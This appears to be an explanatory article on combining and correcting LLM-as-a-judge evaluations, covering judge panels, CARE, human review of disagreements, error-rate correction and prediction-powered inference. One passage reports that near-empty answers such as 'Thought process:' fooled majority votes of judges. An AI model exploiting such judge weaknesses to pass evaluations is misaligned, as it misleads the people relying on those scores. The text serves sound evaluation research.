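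Choosing members for their differences worked better than adding more of them. Li and colleagues started with the five or seven most accurate judges and replaced at most two. This raised the panel's accuracy by 0.1 to 1.1 percentage points and a measure of its diversity by 25% to 56%. The replacements ranked only 15th to 32nd in accuracy, but the models they replaced, which ranked 1st to 6th, had largely duplicated one another's judgments. The search needs gold labels to measure accuracy, and the smallest gains could be luck, since comparing many panels will turn up some that look slightly better by chance.

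### Weighted votes

To give better judges more influence, Kohli weighted each vote by the judge's accuracy on other items with gold labels. This raised the panel's accuracy on MNLI from 72.0% to 72.2% and did not change it on the other three tests. One reason may be that these weights are nearly equal. A judge that is right 84% of the time gets only 1.2 times as much weight as one that is right 70% of the time, so it can rarely overrule a majority.

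The 1979 Dawid–Skene method estimates each judge's error rates without gold labels, using that judge's agreement with the others. It then uses these rates to estimate the correct labels, and repeats both steps until the estimates stop changing. The method gained 0.8 points on AlphaNLI but lost 1.3 on MNLI. When judges share an error, it treats the error as correct and gives more weight to the judges that make it.

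All nine judges were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 MNLI items. No weighting of their votes could have produced the right label for these items, because no judge chose it.

A 2026 study from Rwanda in *npj Digital Medicine* found a similar failure. It compared clinicians' ratings of 524 clinical answers with ratings from five LLM judges and from juries that combined the judges with different weights. No judge or jury matched the clinicians' ratings on demographic bias. Weighting can't correct such a failure when all the judges err in the same direction. If clinicians give an answer a 2 and the five judges give it between 3 and 5, every weighted average is also between 3 and 5.

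### Modelling what the judges share

Zhao, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *CARE*, try to separate the shared errors from the quality of the answers. They assume that hidden factors other than quality, which they call confounders, affect several judges at once. Length is one example. With a single confounder, the idea is roughly this:

score_j = a_j × Q + b_j × C + e_j

Q is the quality of the answer, C is the confounder and e_j is judge j's own noise. a_j and b_j describe how strongly judge j responds to Q and C. Averaging many judges removes most of the noise, but if they all give longer answers higher scores, the effect of length, which is C in this case, remains.

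CARE looks for these factors in the judges' scores, without any gold labels. The version for numerical scores has four steps:

1. Calculate how closely each pair of judges' scores are related after accounting for all the other judges.
2. Split these relations into direct links between a few judges and a part that a small number of hidden factors can explain.
3. Treat the strongest hidden factor as quality and the others as confounders.
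4. Score each answer using only the weights of the quality factor.

A second version, for labels and preferences, divides the judges into three groups whose remaining errors are roughly independent. It then estimates the factors from patterns across all three groups.

Zhao and colleagues tested CARE on 12 public datasets with 11 to 20 small judges. On all six scoring datasets, its scores were closer to the human ones than those of any other method tested. The largest improvement they report is a 26.8% reduction in error on UltraFeedback relative to a majority vote, which is an odd way to combine numerical scores. Relative to a simple average, the reduction was about 9%.

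On the other six datasets, the second version was more accurate than both majority voting and averaging. The gain was largest for summaries, where accuracy rose from 60.0% with majority voting to 81.4%. On Chatbot Arena votes, the second version reached only 56.4% and the first 58.0%. The best single judge that Yang, Hou and Yang tested in 2026 reached 74.2% on a sample of such votes. The samples differ, but combining small judges, even cleverly, probably doesn't work as well as using a strong one.

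CARE also made some attacks on the judges less effective. When an answer was only the words "Thought process:", a majority of the judges accepted it 67.4% of the time, and CARE never did. CARE still accepted the answer "Solution" 37.1% of the time.

The third step is the most doubtful because it assumes that quality is what the judges' scores have most in common. If the judges all responded more strongly to length than to quality, CARE would mistake length for quality and discard quality as the confounder. The researchers suggest using a small set of human ratings to identify the right factor when this assumption may fail. CARE also can't detect a bias that adds the same amount to every score, because a constant leaves no pattern in the data.

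Kohli argues that methods like CARE face the same limit as other voting rules, because judges from the same company are only slightly more alike than judges from different companies. He didn't test CARE, and the argument isn't convincing, since CARE doesn't assume that confounders are grouped by company. It is designed to detect influences that affect all the judges to different degrees, such as a preference for long answers. But neither study compares CARE with the best single judge on the same data, so it is unclear whether CARE would close much of the gap that Kohli found.

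### Sending disagreements to people

A panel's disagreements can also show which verdicts need checking. Dussert proposes this for monitoring legal compliance. If the judges' scores for an answer vary by less than a set amount, the system accepts them, and otherwise a person decides. Dussert leaves the test of this idea to future work, but Kohli's results on MNLI allow a rough one:

| Votes of the nine judges | Items | Majority verdict wrong |
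| --- | --- | --- |
| All the same | 319 | 29 |
| At least one different | 681 | 251 |

Sending every disagreement to a person would have caught 251 of the 280 errors, or 90%. If the person always gave the gold label, accuracy would have risen from 72% to 97%. But people would have had to judge 68% of the items. Sending only the closest votes would reduce the work but miss more errors.

Human evaluators are expensive in specialized fields. *Large language models for frontline healthcare support in low-resource settings*, an earlier study in Rwanda, paid its expert evaluators US$9.17 per assessment. It estimates that even at a tenth of that rate, checking one question per working day from each of the country's roughly 60,000 community health workers would cost over $13 million a year.

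Some systems use agreement as a condition for acceptance. *Vibe Coding on Trial* (2026) studies panels that accept a database query written by an LLM only when every judge approves it. Such a rule is safer than a majority vote, but shared errors make it less safe than it looks. Suppose two judges each approve 20% of faulty queries. If their errors are independent, both approve 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% of them. If the correlation between their errors is r, the share is:

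0.2² + r × 0.2 × 0.8

At r = 0.5, this is 12%, three times as much. The rule also rejects every good query that even one judge dislikes.

Neither voting nor disagreement can reveal an error that every judge on the panel makes. In the MNLI test, all nine judges chose the same wrong label 29 times, which is 9.1% of their unanimous verdicts. Kohli calculates that about 0.02% would have been wrong if the judges had erred independently. To find such errors, people must also check some of the unanimous verdicts. At the MNLI rate, a random sample of 50 would contain four or five errors on average.

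## Correcting results with human labels

Human labels on a sample of verdicts show how often the judge errs and in which direction. An evaluator can use them to correct the reported total without changing the judge or its individual verdicts.

Suppose a judge passes 70% of 10,000 answers from one model. People then label 200 more answers, a random sample from the same source, and the judge marks those too:

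| | People: right | People: wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Judge: pass | 104 | 36 |
| Judge: fail | 5 | 55 |

People accept 109 of the 200 answers (54.5%), while the judge passes 140 (70%).

### Correction by error rates

The judge's sensitivity is the share of right answers it passes, here 104 of 109, or about 0.95. Its specificity is the share of wrong answers it fails, 55 of 91, or about 0.60. Both affect the judged pass rate:

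Judged rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

Solving for the true rate gives the correction:

True rate = (judged rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

For a judged rate of 70%, the corrected rate is 0.30 / 0.55, or about 54.5%. Rogan and Gladen proposed the formula in 1978 for imperfect tests such as medical screening. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to LLM judges.

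The judge in the example overstates true rates below about 89% and understates higher ones. It also shrinks differences, so two models that are really 10 points apart look only 5.5 points apart.

Dividing by 0.55 undoes this but also enlarges any error in the judged rate. Sensitivity and specificity are uncertain too, because they come from a small sample. Lee and colleagues therefore give an interval that includes all three sources of uncertainty. Without their adjustments for small samples, the variance is:

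Variance = [ p(1 − p)/N + (1 − θ)² × q₀(1 − q₀)/m₀ + θ² × q₁(1 − q₁)/m₁ ] / (q₀ + q₁ − 1)²

Here p is the judged rate on N answers, θ is the corrected rate, q₀ is specificity and q₁ is sensitivity. In the labelled sample, people marked m₀ answers wrong and m₁ right.

In the example, the 95% interval runs from about 45% to 64%. An interval based only on the judge's 10,000 verdicts would run from 69.1% to 70.9%, far above the corrected rate. Nearly four-fifths of the variance comes from the specificity term, which is estimated from only 91 wrong answers. Lee and colleagues suggest labelling a small pilot sample first, then using it to choose how many right and wrong answers to include in the rest. Here their rule would give about 110 wrong answers and 90 right ones, which would reduce the margin of error from 9.4 points to 8.9. But an evaluator usually can't tell which answers are wrong until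 people have labelled them.

Low specificity is common in lenient judges. *LLM-As-a-Judge Bias*, from AICET, an educational technology centre at the National University of Singapore, reports that 14 judges recognized valid feedback over 96% of the time but caught invalid feedback less than 25% of the time. At 0.96 and 0.25, the correction divides by 0.21, so a one-point error in the judged rate becomes an error of almost five points. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the lowest sensitivity of the 14, at 83.8%, but the highest specificity, at 53.5%. Correcting its results would magnify errors less than correcting those of a typical judge in the group, because the divisor would be 0.37.

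Correcting a weak judge's results can give a less precise estimate than using the human labels alone. In the example, the 200 human labels alone give a margin of 6.9 points, compared with 9.4 after the correction. Lee and colleagues calculated that if sensitivity and specificity are equal, both must be above about 0.85 for the correction to improve on the human labels alone, even with unlimited judge verdicts. If both are 0.90, the correction helps only when the true rate is between 17% and 83%.

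None of the seven judges tested on Chatbot Arena comparisons met the condition, although stronger ones such as Claude Opus 4.6 came closer. GPT-4.1-mini did meet it on AlpacaEval, so meeting the condition depends on the task as well as the judge.

The researchers also used GPT-4.1-mini to estimate the Chatbot Arena win rates of six models from 2023. Correcting these estimates with a tenth of the human labels reduced the bias for every model, and the 95% intervals contained the true win rate 95% to 99% of the time. But the intervals were 18 to 27 points wide on average, too wide to distinguish models with similar win rates.

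### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, introduced for scientific data such as astronomy and genomics, corrects the average directly:

Estimate = judge's mean on the N unlabelled items + mean of (human label − judge's verdict) on the n labelled items

In the example, the judge wrongly passed 36 of the 200 labelled answers and wrongly failed 5. The mean difference between the human and judge labels is (5 − 36) / 200, or −15.5 points, so the corrected pass rate is 70 − 15.5 = 54.5%. The method doesn't depend on how the judge works, but the labelled items must be a random sample of the kind of items in the report.

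The variance has two parts:

Variance = variance of the judge's verdicts / N + variance of (human label − judge's verdict) / n

With many judged items, the first part almost disappears. The second is small if the judge and the people rarely differ or always differ by nearly the same amount. A judge that gave every essay exactly two points too many would have a large bias, but a handful of human scores would be enough to remove it. Right-or-wrong verdicts can't be off by a constant amount, so a judge that often errs always leaves some uncertainty.

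If the differences vary too much, the estimate can be less precise than the human labels alone. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?*, a 2026 paper on choosing automatic metrics, uses a version that multiplies every judge verdict by a weight λ:

Estimate = λ × judge's mean on the N items + mean of (human label − λ × judge's verdict) on the n items

Setting λ = 1 gives the plain method, and setting λ = 0 ignores the judge. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) explains that the estimate stays unbiased for any fixed λ, and that a suitable λ keeps the variance no higher than with human labels alone. In the example, the best λ is about 0.65.

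| Method | Estimate | 95% margin of error |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Judge alone, 10,000 verdicts | 70.0% | 0.9 points |
| People alone, 200 labels | 54.5% | 6.9 points |
| Error-rate correction | 54.5% | 9.4 points |
| Prediction-powered inference, λ = 1 | 54.5% | 6.0 points |
| Prediction-powered inference, λ = 0.65 | 54.5% | 5.5 points |

The error-rate correction does worse because it uses the labels only to measure the judge's errors. It doesn't use the fact that people accepted 54.5% of a random sample, which is also evidence about the true rate. With the best weight, prediction-powered inference makes an estimate from the 200 labels about as precise as one from 313 labels alone.

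### The limit of one half

In *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) proved a limit on how many human labels such methods can save. Their main result covers right-or-wrong scores and random samples, and applies to every unbiased method that doesn't model how the scores depend on the individual question. It also assumes that the judge agrees with the correct labels at least half the time, but no more often than the model under test answers correctly.

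The proof has two steps. Dorner and colleagues first show that no unbiased method has a lower variance than prediction-powered inference with the best λ. If ρ is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the human labels, each human label is then worth at most this many:

1 / (1 − ρ²)

The second step shows that ρ² can't exceed one half under these assumptions, so each label is worth at most two.

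A simple count makes the second step plausible. The judge makes at least as many errors as the model, and both totals include the wrong answers that the judge passes. The judge's other errors are right answers that it fails, and the model's other errors are wrong answers that the judge fails. The judge therefore fails at least as many right answers as wrong ones, so at least half of the answers it fails are right.

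For example, suppose the model gets 90 of 100 answers right and the judge agrees with people on 90 of them. In the best case, the judge marks all ten wrong answers as wrong, along with ten right ones. Then ρ² is 0.44 and each human label is worth 1.8 labels used without the judge, so 56 human labels give the same precision as 100 would alone. A judge that passed every answer would agree with people just as often, but it wouldn't reduce the number of human labels needed.

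The savings in practice were usually smaller. Dorner and colleagues tested 2024 models on MMLU and used GPT-4's verdicts on MT-Bench. With ordinary verdicts, the maximum value of a label stayed below two except when leading models judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B on MMLU. Using the probabilities that Llama 3.1 405B assigned to the answers, instead of only its chosen answers, improved the results, and the value slightly exceeded two for Llama 3 70B, which was about 5% less accurate than the judge.

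A judge can reduce the need for human labels further if judging is much easier than answering, as it may be when the judge can run a program to see whether it works. A judge that makes half as many mistakes as the model it evaluates raises the limit from two to four. Better judges don't remove the limit for the newest models, because the limit depends on how accurate the judge is relative to the model.

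### New systems, tasks and judges

Measuring a judge's error rates once and reusing them for every system requires fewer human labels, but it can make a comparison worse. Suppose models A and B are both right 60% of the time, and the judge's sensitivity is 0.95 for both. Its specificity is 0.60 for A but only 0.50 for B, perhaps because B's wrong answers sound more confident.

| | Model A | Model B |
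| --- | --- | --- |
| True rate | 60% | 60% |
| Judged rate | 73% | 77% |
| Rate corrected with A's error rates | 60% | 67% |

The correction increases B's undeserved lead from four points to seven. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) therefore advises evaluators to justify any shared calibration set (the labelled sample used to measure error rates) and to report how the judge's quality differs between models. High overall agreement isn't enough to justify sharing one. Dorner and colleagues show that 85% agreement guarantees the right order only for models more than 30 points apart.

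Labelling a separate sample for each system solves this, but ten systems at 200 labels each would need 2,000 labels. The same problem can arise within one system if the judge evaluates some kinds of answer well and others badly. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) offers an extension that handles this by dividing the answers into groups.

Old labels can also mislead when the task changes. Suppose the judge keeps its sensitivity of 0.95 and specificity of 0.60, but the labelled answers come from an easier task on which the model got 80% right. The judge would have passed 84% of them, four points too many. Prediction-powered inference would subtract those four points from the new judged rate of 70% and report 66%, while the error-rate correction would still give the true rate of 54.5%.

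Lee and colleagues found the same pattern in simulations and prefer the error-rate correction for this reason. But it works only if the judge's error rates stay the same, and a harder task may change them by making wrong answers harder to spot. Prediction-powered inference is the sensible choice when people can label a fresh random sample, and error-rate correction is sensible when the labels are old and there is good reason to think the error rates haven't changed.

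Error rates also apply only to the judge and prompt they were measured with. If an update raised the judge's specificity from 0.60 to 0.75, its judged pass rate in the first example would fall from 70% to 63%, closer to the true rate. Correcting the 63% with the old error rates would give 42%. The human labels remain valid, so the evaluator only has to run the new judge on the labelled answers and recalculate the error rates.

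### Mistakes in the human labels

All these methods treat the human labels as correct. If reviewers wrongly accept some answers, the correction reproduces their mistakes, and the interval does not account for them.

Some of the human correctness labels that Krumdick and colleagues (2025) published with *No Free Labels* are for specialized questions, such as how the cost, equity and consolidation methods of reporting ownership in another company compare. Reviewers who don't know accounting could accept the same fluently worded mistakes as the judge.

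Even experts may apply different standards. The Hindustan Times column *Human gold standards are built, not given* describes a chatbot that correctly explains who qualifies for a government scheme but leaves out the deadline. One reviewer marks the answer correct because the rules are accurate, and another marks it wrong because a citizen could miss the deadline. Collecting more labels won't settle the disagreement until someone decides what the answer should achieve.

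Showing reviewers a model's answer first is especially risky. The column describes a controlled study in which crowdworkers who saw a model's suggestions chose labels closer to those suggestions and became more confident, but worked no faster. The model then scored better against those labels. Yet *Build an expert judge*, a guide from Google's Chrome for Developers, recommends having an LLM write the first labels and experts correct them, which it says is faster.

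That shortcut is unsuitable for measuring a judge's bias if the first labels come from the judge or a similar model. In the example, suppose reviewers saw the judge's verdicts and accepted 18 of its 36 wrong passes. Prediction-powered inference would then give a less accurate estimate (63.5% instead of 54.5%) but a smaller margin of error (4.7 points instead of 6.0). Reviewers should therefore label the sample without seeing any verdicts.

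Evaluators also have to decide how many people should label each item. The Decoder's *AI benchmarks systematically ignore how humans disagree, Google study finds* reports on simulations by Google Research and the Rochester Institute of Technology. Capturing the range of opinion generally took more than ten raters per item, but comparing a model with the majority verdict worked better with many items and a few raters each. Labeling many items with a few raters each therefore suits correcting a pass rate, if the majority verdict is a reasonable standard of correctness.

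Good labels can greatly reduce error even when the judges are poor. According to AICET's *LLM-As-a-Judge Evaluations*, majority voting by 14 judges had a maximum error of 14.8%. Flagging an answer as invalid whenever at least four judges objected reduced this to 2.8%, and a regression calibrated on five human-labelled datasets reduced it to 1.2%. Those labels took about 200 hours of work.

### Google's audit guidance

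In October 2026, Lagonsin (2026), in *Google warns LLM judges are biased & unreliable*, reported on Google's guidance for auditing LLM judges. It has three parts:

- **Stability:** score the same output several times and measure the variance. Large swings suggest that the scoring instructions are ambiguous.
- **Human validation:** compare the judge with human experts, using a measure that corrects for chance agreement.
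- **Several judges:** have separate evaluators score separate qualities, such as accuracy and tone, and run at least two different models on the same output. Disagreement between the models can reveal a decline in quality without immediate human review.

Human validation is the most important part of the audit because the stability check measures noise, not bias, and comparing two models can't reveal an error they share.

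Lagonsin's account mentions no step for correcting the reported score, and a chance-corrected measure can't correct it alone. In the example of 200 answers, Cohen's kappa is 0.57, which doesn't show whether the judge's pass rate is too high or too low. But an evaluator who has labelled a random sample to calculate kappa already has the four counts needed for either correction, so correcting the score needs no extra labels.
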